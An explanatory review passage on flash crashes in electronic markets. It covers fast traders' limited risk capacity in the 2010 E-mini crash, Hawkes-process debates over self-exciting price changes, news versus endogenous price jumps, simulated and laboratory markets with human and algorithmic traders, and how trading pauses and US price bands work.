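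The length of the interval may account for much of the disagreement. If fast traders sell 500 shares in the first 1.5 seconds of a fall and buy 743 in the next 8.5 seconds, a ten-second measure shows them supporting the price with net purchases of 243 shares, while a 1.5-second measure shows them selling 500. Both measures are correct, but the shorter one is closer to when a feedback loop would form. The samples also differ, so the interval may not be the only reason.

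Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020) found in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* that high-frequency traders on the Paris stock exchange used up liquidity during flash crashes, when it was most needed, even when the exchange rewarded them for providing it. Slow traders provided it instead by buying at the reduced prices. The rewards may be enough on an ordinary day but too small to cover the loss from buying in a crash.

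In all these studies, slower or longer-term traders could supply the liquidity that fast traders did not. The E-mini recovered when fundamental and opportunistic buyers came in after the pause. These traders take longer to judge whether a low price is a bargain or a sign of bad news, so many of them have no time to act when a fall lasts only a few seconds.

### How sensible limits can leave too little capacity

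An intermediary's risk-bearing capacity is the largest position it is willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues draw on a 2008 model by Huang and Wang in which firms must pay to be constantly ready to trade. Each firm therefore keeps less capacity than the market would need to absorb a rare large sale. When such a sale comes, the price has to fall until it attracts other buyers, even without bad news.

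The following example uses invented figures. An investor sells 1,000 contracts a minute, and long-term buyers will take 600 a minute at the current price. Sixteen programs each have a limit of 250 contracts, or 4,000 in total.

| Stage | Investor sells per minute | Programs' trading per minute | Others must buy per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten minutes | 1,000 | Buy 400 | 600 |
| Programs reach their limits | 1,000 | None | 1,000 |
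| Programs halve their positions in two minutes | 1,000 | Sell 1,000 | 2,000 |

For ten minutes, the programs' buying masks the shortage of other buyers and the price holds. When the programs reach their limits, other traders must suddenly buy two-thirds more than before. When the programs reduce their positions, the others must buy more than three times the original amount. Every program works as its owner intended. The sequence resembles the one in the E-mini, where fast traders bought about 3,000 contracts and later sold about 2,000 into a falling market.

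The limits make sense for each firm. The E-mini fell by 57.75 index points in the 13 minutes before the pause, which cost the holder of one contract about $2,900. A position of 4,000 contracts held throughout would have lost about $11.6 million. If the 16 fast traders had held all 75,000 contracts, they would have lost about $217 million. According to the 2011 version, the fast traders made money on 6 May, while the slower market makers lost significant amounts during the crash.

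The same reasoning could explain the results for joint events on NASDAQ. A firm willing to risk $1 million in total can use all of it to support one falling share, but if ten fall at once, it can put only $100,000 into each on average.

More firms would add capacity, but the gain could be lost if they all cut their limits at the same time. If each of the 16 programs in the example halved its limit when prices became volatile, their total capacity would drop from 4,000 contracts to 2,000, and adding another 16 programs with the same rule would only restore it to 4,000. The E-mini records show no clear sign of such a cut, because the fast traders' largest positions on 6 May were similar to those on the days before. But trading volume on 6 May was more than twice the average of the previous three days, and the fast traders' capacity had not grown with it.

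## Statistical tests for chain reactions among orders

Most tests for chain reactions use public price data, which do not identify the traders. If traders react to one price change in ways that cause another, price changes should arrive in clusters. Researchers mainly measure this clustering with the Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Seismologists use the same model to describe earthquakes and their aftershocks.

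### How a Hawkes process works

The model gives the expected number of events per second at time t, called the intensity. In its simplest form, this is

λ(t) = μ + nβ × Σ e^(−β(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum covers every earlier event and tᵢ is the time of each one. The background rate μ represents events with outside causes, such as news. Each event adds nβ to the intensity, and this addition fades at a speed set by β.

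Suppose that μ is 0.2, n is 0.5 and β is 0.1. If nothing has happened recently, price changes arrive about once every five seconds. A price change then raises the rate from 0.2 to 0.25 per second, and about 37% of the increase remains after ten seconds.

The extra intensity from one event, added up over all later times, equals n. This is the branching ratio, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. An outside event triggers n events on average, each of those triggers another n, and so on. If n is below 1, the average cluster, including the outside event, has

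1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 / (1 − n) events.

The average cluster contains two events when n is 0.5, ten when n is 0.9 and 100 when n is 0.99. The branching ratio is also the fraction of all events that earlier events triggered, so nine events in ten are triggered when n is 0.9. At n = 1, which physicists call the critical point, the average cluster size becomes infinite. Near this point, a small error in n greatly changes the estimated cluster size. An estimate of 0.95 with a margin of error of 0.04 allows an average cluster of 11 to 100 events.

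The model counts events but does not measure how far the price moves. Ten price changes that alternate up and down can form a large cluster and leave the price where it started, so a high branching ratio does not by itself mean that prices are falling or unstable.

### Whether self-excitation rose with automated trading

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted this model to E-mini data from 1998 to 2010. They counted each change in the mid-price, the average of the best buying and selling prices, as an event, and estimated n separately in windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes. They found that n was about 0.3 until mid-2000, reached 0.6 in 2002 and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. The average cluster therefore grew from about 1.4 price changes to between 3.3 and 5.

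They attribute the rise to automated trading, which grew rapidly over the same period. Busier markets alone do not explain the rise. When they kept each day's number of price changes but randomized their timing within the day, the estimates were clearly lower than those from the real data.

A high n can also result when one investor sells a large holding in many small pieces. This order splitting produces a cluster of price changes, and Filimonov and Sornette count it as part of self-excitation. Their result is therefore compatible with either a single large seller or programs reacting to one another.

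Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract from 1998 to 2011, and their estimates of n stayed close to 1 throughout instead of rising. The main difference is that they allowed an event to influence later ones for longer. In the simple formula above, with β at 0.1, an event's influence is about 8,000 times weaker after 100 seconds than after ten. Hardiman and colleagues used a power law, in which it is only about 14 times weaker.

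With such a long memory, a 30-minute window misses many triggered events. In the simplest version of their power law, the share that arrives later than time T is (τ₀/T)^0.15, where τ₀ is the shortest reaction time. The share that arrives within 30 minutes is 67% if τ₀ is one second and 84% if it is ten milliseconds. Faster reactions therefore raise the estimate of n from a short window even if the true n stays the same.

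Hardiman and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data. They fixed n at 1, shortened the reaction times as in the real market, and applied the earlier method with 30-minute windows. The estimates were below 1 and rose steadily from 1998, much like Filimonov and Sornette's. Both teams agree that short-term self-excitation increased, but they disagree about whether there was more triggering or the same triggering happened sooner.

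### How the estimates can go wrong

Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, using simulations to show that several ordinary features of market data can push the estimate towards 1. The table gives some of their results, and the last row shows the simulation by Hardiman and colleagues.

| Feature of the simulated data or method | True n | Estimated n |
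|---|---|---|
| 1% of the gaps between events replaced by gaps twice as long as the longest | 0.7 | About 0.98 |
| Events bundled once a second, then spread over a millisecond | 0 | About 0.86 |
| Background rate differs by 40% between two halves of the data | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Independent events, matching the real number of price changes each day | 0 | Near 1 |
| Long memory fitted with a short-memory model in 30-minute windows | 1 | Below 1 and rising |

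Shifts in the background rate are the hardest problem to avoid. On a busy day, price changes are close together because there are more of them. A model that assumes a constant background rate can attribute this bunching only to triggering. Adjusting for the average pattern of the trading day helps little with irregular shocks. On 18 September 2007, for example, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by more than investors expected, and trading surged at once. A model with an average daily pattern would attribute much of that surge to triggering, although news clearly caused it.

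Timestamps before 2009 were also written in milliseconds, but delays and bundling in the data feed made them uncertain by roughly 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. Hardiman and colleagues spread events that shared a timestamp over a single millisecond, which left the bunches created by the feed in place.

The fitting procedure can also give a wrong estimate. For March and April 2001, Filimonov and Sornette found one solution with n = 1.11 and a better-fitting one with n = 0.08. Neither value is reliable, because the better-fitting solution implies reactions in less than a millisecond, which could hardly be detected in data with such poor timestamps. For the years after 2006, their best long-memory fits range from about 0.8 to 1.1, so the two teams disagree far more about the early years than the later ones.

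These problems also weaken a result about the flash crash of 6 May 2010. In the 2012 paper, n rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at the peak, which would increase the average cluster from about four price changes to 20. On 27 April 2010, when prices fell by a similar amount after a downgrade of Greek government debt, n barely moved. This difference is consistent with an internal chain reaction during the flash crash and a response to outside news on 27 April. But the mid-price changed 194 times in one second during the flash crash, and a sudden change of pace within a short window can inflate n.

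Filimonov and Sornette also suggest that n could warn of a crash, because it had already risen above the 95th percentile of its usual range by 2:30 p.m. on 6 May. By definition, about one window in 20 exceeds that level, so with a new window every five minutes, this threshold would produce about four alarms on an average day.

### Newer estimates

*Event definition and the branching ratio* (Lee, 2026) suggests that some of the fastest apparent chain reactions come from the way the data are put together. The study covers eight American shares from November 2016 to December 2017 and uses the feed that combines quotes from all the exchanges. When the mid-price rises from $20.005 to $20.015, for example, one exchange's new buying price often reaches the feed before another exchange's outdated selling price disappears. Both prices are then $20.01 for about 0.6 milliseconds, so the feed records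 two mid-price changes instead of one.

About half of all recorded changes were brief states of this kind, or moments when a trade had just used up the best quote. Lee removed them by counting a new price only if it lasted at least a millisecond. Without this filter, the estimated amount of triggering within one second was about three times as high. This error does not affect the E-mini studies, because the E-mini trades on a single exchange.

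Some clustering remained after filtering. Price changes still triggered others over periods from about ten milliseconds to 30 seconds, so there is good evidence of clustering at speeds too fast for people. The filter deletes any genuine reaction that reverses a price within a millisecond, and Lee shows that such reactions cannot be told apart from artefacts in the unfiltered feed. Combined price feeds therefore reveal little about chain reactions faster than a millisecond. The filtered prices also reversed direction more often than the fitted model could reproduce, which is further reason not to treat a cluster as a one-way fall.

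Data from a single exchange avoid the problem of combining feeds. In *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, Maciejewski (2026) followed more than a year of trading in Nasdaq futures and found clusters close to the critical point. The exchange often processed consecutive transactions a fraction of a microsecond apart. That is far shorter than the fastest reaction times measured in London, so these transactions are probably separate responses to the same earlier event, as in the London races. A Hawkes process can fit such a race well even if no trader in it reacts to another. Maciejewski does not try to explain why the orders arrive together.

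The total branching ratio remains uncertain. Estimates from Lee's filtered data never exceeded 0.79, but they varied by a factor of up to 1.7 depending on how often the background rate could change in the model. Lee therefore recommends reporting only the triggering within one or ten seconds. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this caution, which is that a record of limited length provides much better information about the timescales it covers than about total triggering.

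A value just below 1 could also be an average of very different conditions. According to *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026), a model with a constant n gives such a value when the data contain a short episode with n above 1. In the paper's example, n is 1.35 during the episode. At that level, one event leads to about 20 in the tenth generation, while at 0.8 the chain has usually died out by then. A single estimate of n cannot distinguish a market that is usually stable but occasionally explosive from one that is always close to instability, and the two need different safeguards.

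### Price jumps with and without news

Another approach is to look for large price moves that no news can explain. Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues (2008), in *Stock price jumps*, compared one-minute price moves with company news for about 160 American shares from November 2005 to June 2006. They counted a move as a jump if it was more than four times the recent average. Each share had seven or eight jumps a day, but only one news item every three days.

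Jumps by this definition happen in about 2% of trading minutes, so they are not very unusual. With a threshold of eight times the average, jumps happened once every day and a half, only twice as often as news. Stronger evidence is that the chance of a jump only about doubled in the two minutes after news, so most news items caused no jump.

News about the whole economy did not explain most of the jumps either. Joulin and colleagues assumed that such news was the cause whenever at least about 10% of shares jumped in the same minute. This accounted for only 13% of individual jumps, or 21% when they added jumps by whole industries. They also found that the largest moves did not come from the largest trades, and they suspect that brief shortages of waiting orders caused them. A jump without news may therefore come from one ordinary order in a thin order book rather than a chain reaction.

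If price changes trigger one another, a price jump should usually follow a build-up of smaller moves, whereas surprising news should cause a sudden jump. *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2021) tested this with 300 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange from 2015 to 2020. It grouped jumps that came close together and removed those that affected more than 30 stocks. Only 1,073 of the remaining 106,680 groups, or 1%, came at about the same time as company news.

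Volatility rose slowly before jumps without news, starting up to 75 minutes earlier, but hardly rose before jumps with news. It also faded more slowly after jumps without news. In the fitted curves, about 16% of the extra volatility present one minute after these jumps remained after 100 minutes, compared with 4% for news jumps. These differences are averages, and individual jumps are harder to classify. In random pairs with one jump of each kind, the shape of the activity identified the news jump 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

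A 75-minute build-up is also far too slow to be purely a contest among fast programs. Marcaccioli and colleagues expect the final loss of liquidity to happen much faster, but one-minute data cannot show it. Christensen and colleagues found that many apparent jumps in such coarse data are bursts of smaller moves, so a whole sub-second chain reaction could lie within a single data point.

In *Riding Wavelets* (2024), Aubrun, Morel and colleagues classified price jumps by shape, without using news labels. They measured how returns and volatility varied over different timescales in the hour before and the hour after each of 37,452 jumps in 301 American shares from 2015 to 2022. Only 4.3% of the jumps happened within three minutes of news, but about half had most of their activity after the jump, the pattern expected of an outside shock.

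Missing news could explain part of this large gap. Sudden causes inside the market could explain another part, since Marcaccioli and colleagues note that a mistaken order or a faulty program can also cause a jump without a build-up. The shape of a jump is therefore a more reliable guide to whether its cause was gradual or sudden than to whether the cause came from inside or outside the market.

Other researchers give news a larger role. *The Arrival of News and Return Jumps in Stock Markets* (2019) cites evidence that jumps are likely soon after news. *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (2026) uses a language model to match market-wide jumps with news reports and links about a fifth of them to surprises in economic data. It describes the evidence for individual companies as mixed.

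The choice of hours probably explains some of the disagreement. Companies release most major news when the market is closed. Aubrun and colleagues studied only the period from 10:30 a.m. to 3:00 p.m. and excluded days with Federal Reserve announcements. Their 4.3% is a fair estimate for the quieter part of the day, but it understates the importance of news overall.

### Jumps in many shares at once

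A chain reaction could also spread from one company's shares to another's. *Collective synchronization and high frequency systemic instabilities in financial markets* (Calcagnile, Bormetti and colleagues, 2015) found that large price moves in American shares had become significantly more synchronised since 2001. The paper reproduced the pattern with a Hawkes process in which a jump in one share's price raises the chance of jumps in others. However, prices would also jump together if programs followed the same rule or investors traded whole baskets of shares.

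In the later data, 43% of jumps happened in the same minute as a jump in another share. Aubrun and colleagues counted 2,534 such joint jumps, which involved about six shares on average. They argue that many spread by contagion, for two reasons. The number of shares affected follows a power law, as a simple branching model predicts. In many of the largest joint jumps, the shares' returns were uncorrelated before and after the jump, which would be surprising if one common cause had moved them all.

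Some joint jumps clearly had a common cause. At 2:13 p.m. on 24 September 2019, 248 shares jumped in the same minute when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump. The company-news label did not capture this event, so the absence of a label is weak evidence of contagion. One-minute data also cannot show which share moved first.

### Whether people did the same more slowly

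If the estimates by Hardiman and colleagues are right, chains of price changes were as long in 1998 as in 2011, and only the reactions became faster. The shortest reaction time in their model fell roughly exponentially, at a rate close to the growth in computer speed. *Why have asset price properties changed so little in 200 years* (2016) reports that the probability of price jumps has been much more stable than volatility, and concludes that most jumps arise inside the market.

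This is reasonable evidence that self-caused jumps do not require computers, but weaker evidence that automation left the chains unchanged, because the estimates of n for 1998 depend on the worst timestamps and the most disputed assumptions. A long history of jumps also does not show whether the same process caused them in each period. Even if the process was the same, faster reactions leave people less time to stop a chain.

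## Simulated markets and laboratory markets with people and programs

All the evidence so far comes from real markets, where each event happens only once. To measure how much fast traders worsened the crash of 6 May 2010, researchers would have to repeat that afternoon without them, which is impossible in a real market but easy in a simulation. Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2022) point out in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* that a model can run many times under different conditions. Laboratory markets, in which paid volunteers trade against programs, offer similar control on a smaller scale.

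### A copy of the 2010 futures market

Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2012), in *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500*, simulated the market where the 2010 crash began. Their agents have no strategy and send largely random orders, but each class matches the speed and usual order-book position of a real group of traders. Veryzhenko and Oriol, in *Post Flash Crash Recovery*, list the classes as fundamental traders, market makers, high-frequency traders, small traders and opportunistic traders, which are similar to the groups in the E-mini account records.

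*Effects of Limit Order Book Information Level on Market Stability Metrics* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2014) describes the sequence of the crash in a related model and gives the price thresholds. The crash starts with a large automated sale. Automated traders start to withdraw once the price is 24 ticks (6 index points) below its moving average. Fundamental traders withdraw when the price is 70 ticks (17.5 points) from its level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading if the fall accelerates sharply.

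The 2012 paper reports that its experiments confirmed the leading explanation of the crash. According to Veryzhenko and Oriol, the researchers concluded that high-frequency traders had produced the "hot potato" effect. "Confirmed" is too strong, because a simulated crash shows only that the official account could work. If the modellers program agents to leave the market at a certain price, the agents' departure doesn't show why real traders left.

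Of the warning signs the 2014 paper tested in its model, those based on the most detailed order records best predicted simulated crashes. They also gave a minute's warning of two real crashes, the 2010 crash and a fall in crude oil futures on 17 September 2012. Two successes are too few to estimate how often such warnings would be false.

### Adding fast traders to a slow market

In *Rock around the Clock*, Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues (2014) simulated a market to make a comparison that real markets do not allow. Their model has 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones, who trade a single share over 1,200 one-minute rounds. Slow traders act every 10 to 40 minutes. They either follow the recent price trend or trade towards an estimate of the share's value, and they tend to switch to whichever rule has been more profitable.

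A fast trader acts only if the last price change exceeded its own threshold, which lies between 0 and 20%. It buys or sells with equal probability. It bases the size of its order on the quantity waiting on the other side of the book and sets the price within 1% of the best quote. Any untraded part of the order expires at the end of the round.

The market ran 50 times with the fast traders and 50 times without them. A flash crash meant a fall of at least 5% followed by a recovery within 30 minutes. Runs with the fast traders averaged 8.8 crashes and had four times the volatility of runs without them, which had no crashes.

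Traders who choose at random can all end up selling together when only a few are active. A price change of 1% activates about five of the 100 fast traders, and the chance that at least four of the five choose to sell is 19%. A change of 10% activates about 50, and the chance that at least 40 choose to sell is about one in 84,000. A crash therefore starts when a few fast traders happen to sell into an order book with a wide spread. It ends because the falling price activates many more fast traders, whose orders are split about evenly between buying and selling. In the crowding model, by contrast, crashes happen because too many programs follow the same rule.

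Jacob Leal and colleagues then made the fast traders' orders expire later. The last column of the table shows the number of crashes multiplied by their average length.

| Minutes before a fast trader's order expires | Crashes per run | Average length in minutes | Minutes of crash per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 14.1 | 124 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 17.4 | 54 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 20.1 | 43 |
| 15 | 1.7 | 19.0 | 32 |
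| 20 | 1.0 | 24.0 | 24 |

In this model, quick cancellation makes crashes more common but shorter. Fast traders whose orders expire at once trade more aggressively against the slow traders' orders, which widens the spread and makes a large fall more likely. But after a crash, quick cancellation clears away orders at the crash price, so new quotes can reflect the recovery. The effect on frequency is much larger, so keeping fast traders' orders open for 20 minutes cuts the total time spent in crashes by about four-fifths. The true reduction may be greater, because the average in the last row is exactly one crash with almost no variation, which suggests that the researchers left out runs without a crash.

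The experiment does not isolate speed, because the fast traders also follow different rules from the slow ones. Each round lasts one minute, so the fast traders react no faster than an attentive person could. The results are better evidence about trading triggered by price changes than about trading in milliseconds.

### One simulated crash, step by step

A Bank of England staff paper comes closer to isolating speed. Kårvik, Noss and colleagues (2018), in *The deeds of speed*, simulated the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar with five traders:

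- A random trader sends market orders of random size and direction.
- A value trader buys when the price is below its estimate of the pound's value and sells when it is above.
- A momentum trader buys after rises and sells after falls, up to a limit on its position.
- Two market makers post limit orders on both sides. They offer less and quote wider spreads when the price has been moving.

In each second of a simulated 7.5-hour day, each trader has a fixed chance of being able to act. The researchers first chose these chances so that the prices resembled real ones. The value trader could act in 15% of seconds and the momentum trader in only 3%, and prices were stable. The researchers then raised the chances for the momentum trader and one of the market makers but left their rules alone. Flash crashes appeared. One of them went as follows:

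1. Just before 2:13:30 p.m., the random trader sends a large sell order, which uses up many of the waiting buy orders and lowers the price.
2. The fast market maker treats the sale as a sign that the pound is worth less, and lowers its quotes.
3. The momentum trader sells because the price has dropped.
4. The fast market maker withdraws most of its orders and widens its spread, so depth collapses.
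5. The momentum trader's next sales go to the slow market maker, whose holdings grow, and the price drops further. This prompts more selling and more withdrawal.
6. The value trader finally gets a turn, finds the pound cheap and buys until the price recovers.

Crashes became more common as the two fast traders acted more often. Neither speeding up only one of them nor starting with a large order was enough, so crashes in the model required both faster selling and faster withdrawal. Kårvik and colleagues contrast this with a 2013 simulation by Brewer and others, in which a large initial price move could cause a crash by itself. The two models reproduce the disagreement in the trade records over whether a single large order or a feedback loop causes crashes, but they cannot settle it.

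In this model, a faster momentum trader sells more as well as sooner, and the researchers do not separate the two effects. The trader looks at the price change over roughly the last ten seconds, and in the fitted version a fall of 0.1% leads it to sell about 100 units each time it acts. A sudden fall affects its decisions for nine seconds. If it can act in 3% of seconds, it responds 0.27 times on average and sells about 27 units. If it can act in half of them, it responds 4.5 times and would sell about 450 units without its position limit of 300. Some of the extra crashes may therefore come from the amount of selling, and a version that kept the total constant would show how many.

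### Tuned models and the rate of crashes

Kårvik and colleagues used data from a week that included the sterling crash of October 2016. Bank Underground's *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018) reports that the fall lasted around 40 seconds. The model runs in one-second steps, so it could represent a fall of that length but not events shorter than a second.

Kårvik and colleagues matched their model to eight statistics of real prices, such as volatility and the frequency of extreme changes. In 53% of simulated days, all eight fell within margins they had set using prices from 3 October, four days before the crash. They did not use data on real traders to set the higher speeds that produced crashes. The model therefore supports a link between speed and crashes, but not a prediction of how many crashes a real market should have.

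Passing such tests is also weak evidence about fast traders, because prices in the model by Jacob Leal and colleagues had realistic statistical properties both with and without them. The model's crash rate, however, is far too high. Each run covers 20 hours of trading, so 8.8 crashes per run amount to almost three in a normal American trading day. Real American shares had one crash like that of May 2010 in more than five years.

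Another limitation is that the agents follow fixed rules. Real firms would change their programs if crashes kept costing them money, or if an exchange changed its rules. Kårvik and colleagues warn that their results might therefore not reliably predict the effects of policies.

The newer model by Gao and colleagues avoids the problem of coarse time steps by generating E-mini prices at millisecond scale. They varied the volume of the large sale, how often agents traded and how much inventory each could hold, and found that these conditions affect the severity of a crash. They also applied the model to sub-second events. Millisecond prices can be compared more closely with real trade records, but several sets of rules can still produce the same price path.

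### People against programs in Bristol

Laboratory markets include real people, who can change their behaviour in ways that nobody has programmed. The main laboratory studies of fast trading took place at the University of Bristol, where De Luca, Szostek and colleagues (2011) prepared an early report for the British government, *Studies on interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*. Cartlidge and Cliff (2018) review the experiments that followed in *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments*.

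Each market had six people and six programs, with three buyers and three sellers in each group. Traders received a stream of orders to fill, each with a limit price. For example, a buyer who could pay up to 250 and bought at 210 made a profit of 40. Whenever a person received an order, a program in the same role received an identical one. All the programs used the same strategy, which had outperformed rival strategies in earlier tests, and paused for a set time between actions.

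The largest experiment, on 21 March 2012, tested whether the market would change abruptly near human reaction times, as Johnson and colleagues had inferred from share prices. Cartlidge and Cliff, in *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, report 24 ten-minute markets with 24 students, in four sessions of six markets. They discarded one market after a computer fault. If people and programs mixed freely, about half of all trades would be between two people or between two programs. Efficiency in the table is the profit traders earned as a share of what they would have earned if every trade had taken place at the price that balances supply and demand.

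| Programs' pause | Markets | Trades between two people or two programs | People's efficiency | Efficiency of the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 6 | 58.5% | 97.5% | 98.4% |
| 1 second | 5 | 54.2% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| 5 seconds | 6 | 53.5% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 47.5% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

People and programs each traded among themselves more often when the programs were faster, but only the markets with the fastest programs differed clearly from an even mix. Market efficiency hardly changed.

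### A gradual change

Cartlidge and Cliff looked for a sharp change but found "a progressive response rather than a step-change", which they still offer as tentative support for the transition. The summary on the Government Office for Science's *Computer trading* page is misleading because it describes a "sudden change" to a market in which people cannot take part. In the laboratory, 41.5% of trades were between a person and a program even when the programs were at their fastest.

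The experiment could easily have missed a sharp change, because it tested no speed between 0.1 seconds and one second, where Johnson and colleagues place the transition. The pauses were also not true reaction times. A new order to fill or a new trade ended a pause early, so a program with a ten-second pause could sometimes respond at once. Because the same six people traded in all six markets of a session, the 23 results come from only four independent groups.

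The separation may also have a simple explanation. People and programs received identical orders at the same moment, so fast programs could often trade with one another before anyone had typed a price. That left people to trade mostly with each other. This would produce a gradual change as the programs got faster, without any new kind of market behaviour.

An earlier experiment, in 2011, seemed to show that fast programs reduced market efficiency. It produced seven usable markets of 20 minutes each. Overall efficiency was 96.0% in the four markets where programs paused for ten seconds and 93.6% in the three where they paused for 0.1 seconds. Efficiency fell most for people, from 96.3% to 90.6%.

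Cartlidge and Cliff later traced much of this to a programming error. The programs accepted the best price whenever the spread was below 15%. If the best offers were to buy at 186 and to sell at 214, a program might pay 214. In 2012, they cut the threshold to 1%, and the loss of efficiency disappeared. By then, Johnson and colleagues had cited the Bristol work in support of their own findings, on the grounds that fast programs made the laboratory market inefficient. That description fits the 2011 markets but not the better-designed ones of 2012.

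The error is still informative because it did little harm when the programs were slow. Cartlidge and Cliff suggest that people's trading dampens faulty behaviour at human speeds but cannot do so when programs trade mostly with one another. A 2016 pilot study in Ningbo, China, is consistent with this. Its programs could place loss-making orders, and prices settled normally when the programs paused for ten seconds but not when they paused for 0.1 seconds. There were too few markets to treat this explanation as more than a promising hypothesis.

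### Laboratory markets that can crash

The Bristol markets could not have produced a crash at any speed, because each trader could only buy or only sell, and the researchers controlled the flow of orders and the limit prices. Cartlidge and Cliff therefore used the separation of people and programs as a proxy for instability. This is a poor proxy, since programs can trade mainly with one another while prices remain steady, as happened in 2012.

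The University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets* describes an experiment in which participants could trade by hand and also start, stop and replace trading programs. The experiment used a type of market that reliably produces price bubbles. Bubbles were as large and as frequent as in markets with only manual trading, but flash crashes and sudden price surges occurred early in the sessions, and none occurred under manual trading. Spreads were also wider in the early periods. This is more direct evidence that programs can destabilise a market, even when people control them. But the crashes happened while participants were still new to the market, so their frequency is a poor guide to how often crashes would occur among experienced firms.

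The effect of fast programs also depends on the type of order they send. In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023) replaced some human traders with programs that could react faster to public news. Programs that posted limit orders raised the total gains from trading, but the increase went to the programs. Equally fast programs that sent market orders did not change the total.

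## Trading pauses and price limits: what they did

Some exchange safeguards work the same way whatever causes a crash. A trading pause, also called a halt or circuit breaker, automatically stops trading for seconds to minutes after a large price move. A price band blocks trades outside a moving price range. Both have long been used in real markets, with some clear failures as well as successes.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

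The E-mini's fall on 6 May 2010 ended with a five-second trading pause. According to *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010), by the then chief executive of CME, much of the final drop before the pause came from stop-loss orders. Similar orders deepened the sterling crash of 2016.

1. At about 2:45:27 p.m., several traders sell and push the price from just under 1,070 index points to 1,062.
2. This sets off a stop order to sell 150 contracts. Its sales lower the price to 1,060.25 and set off more stop orders, which lower it to 1,059.
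3. Another stop order for 150 contracts sells down to 1,056, where it would set off still more.
4. The price has now moved six points through stop orders, the most that CME's rule allows, so the exchange stops trading.
5. For five seconds, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place.
6. An auction like the one that opens each trading day sets a single price of 1,056.75, and normal trading resumes.

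The drop of 12.75 points, or 1.2%, took about half a second, which meets Nanex's size and time criteria for a sub-second event. The last six points took five milliseconds and about 400 contracts. This is an unusually clear example of a feedback loop, because the record shows which sales triggered which orders. No trading firm's program had to react, since the exchange's own computer released each stop order when the price reached it.

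CME also limited how far a single stop order could move the price, to three points below its trigger price. The last stop order moved the price the full three points, which would then have triggered more stop orders. The pause could stop orders from triggering one another, which a limit on each order could not, because the pause applied to their combined effect.

### Why five seconds could be enough

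Trades trigger stop orders, so pausing trading also keeps new ones from being triggered. The auction then matches buyers and sellers at one price. Suppose stop orders are about to sell 400 contracts, and the remaining buyers want 100 at 1,055, 100 at 1,052 and 200 at 1,048. In continuous trading, the price would drop to 1,048, ignoring the limit on single orders. If other traders offer to buy 400 contracts at 1,056 during the pause, the stop orders can sell all 400 at that price.

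The pause lasted five seconds, which is a long time for a program and a thousand times as long as the last six-point drop took. An attentive person could notice the pause and send an order in that time, but could hardly find out why prices had fallen. The pause therefore mainly helped programs and people who already had a view of what the E-mini was worth. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of the joint CFTC and SEC advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but might be too short after major news.

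Prices rose by 40 points in the three minutes after the auction. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence that the pause caused the recovery. The pause began when prices were at an extreme and the order book was almost empty. Prices often recover from such a point on their own, as they did after many sub-second events in 2007 and 2008. The labelling of late SPY trades at nearly the same time may also have helped prices recover.

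According to FIA's *CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee*, spreads soon returned to normal after the pause, but order book depth remained much lower than before.

Hild (2011), in a presentation for the CFTC, counted 77 pauses of this kind in CME's markets in 2010, eight of them in equity contracts. A better test of their effect would compare prices after all 77 pauses with prices after similar falls that almost triggered a pause.

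### How the US price bands work

The E-mini's pause did not apply to individual shares, some of which fell much further. In June 2010, American exchanges introduced a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. Price bands, known as "limit up-limit down", gradually replaced this rule from April 2013.

*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), summarises the American rules. For most shares, the price limits lie 5%, 10% or 20% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes, depending on the share's price. These percentages double near the start and end of the trading day. If the best quotes stay at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

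In this example, a share has averaged $50.00 over the previous five minutes and has a 5% band, so it cannot trade below $47.50. A trader sends a market order to sell 1,000 shares.

| Buying price | Shares wanted | Sold without a band | Sold with the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| $49.00 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| $47.50 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| $45.00 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| $40.00 | 400 | 100 | 0 |

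The band limits the price drop to 5% instead of 20%, leaving the last 200 shares for sale at $47.50. If buyers don't take them within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Under the 2010 rule, the trade at $40.00 would have gone through before the pause.

The price band works at any speed because the exchange checks the price before each trade. It would have cut short the 2010 event in which SMCI shares rose 26% in 25 milliseconds. But most sub-second events are far too small to reach the band, since the average fall in the 2007–2008 data was 1.39%.

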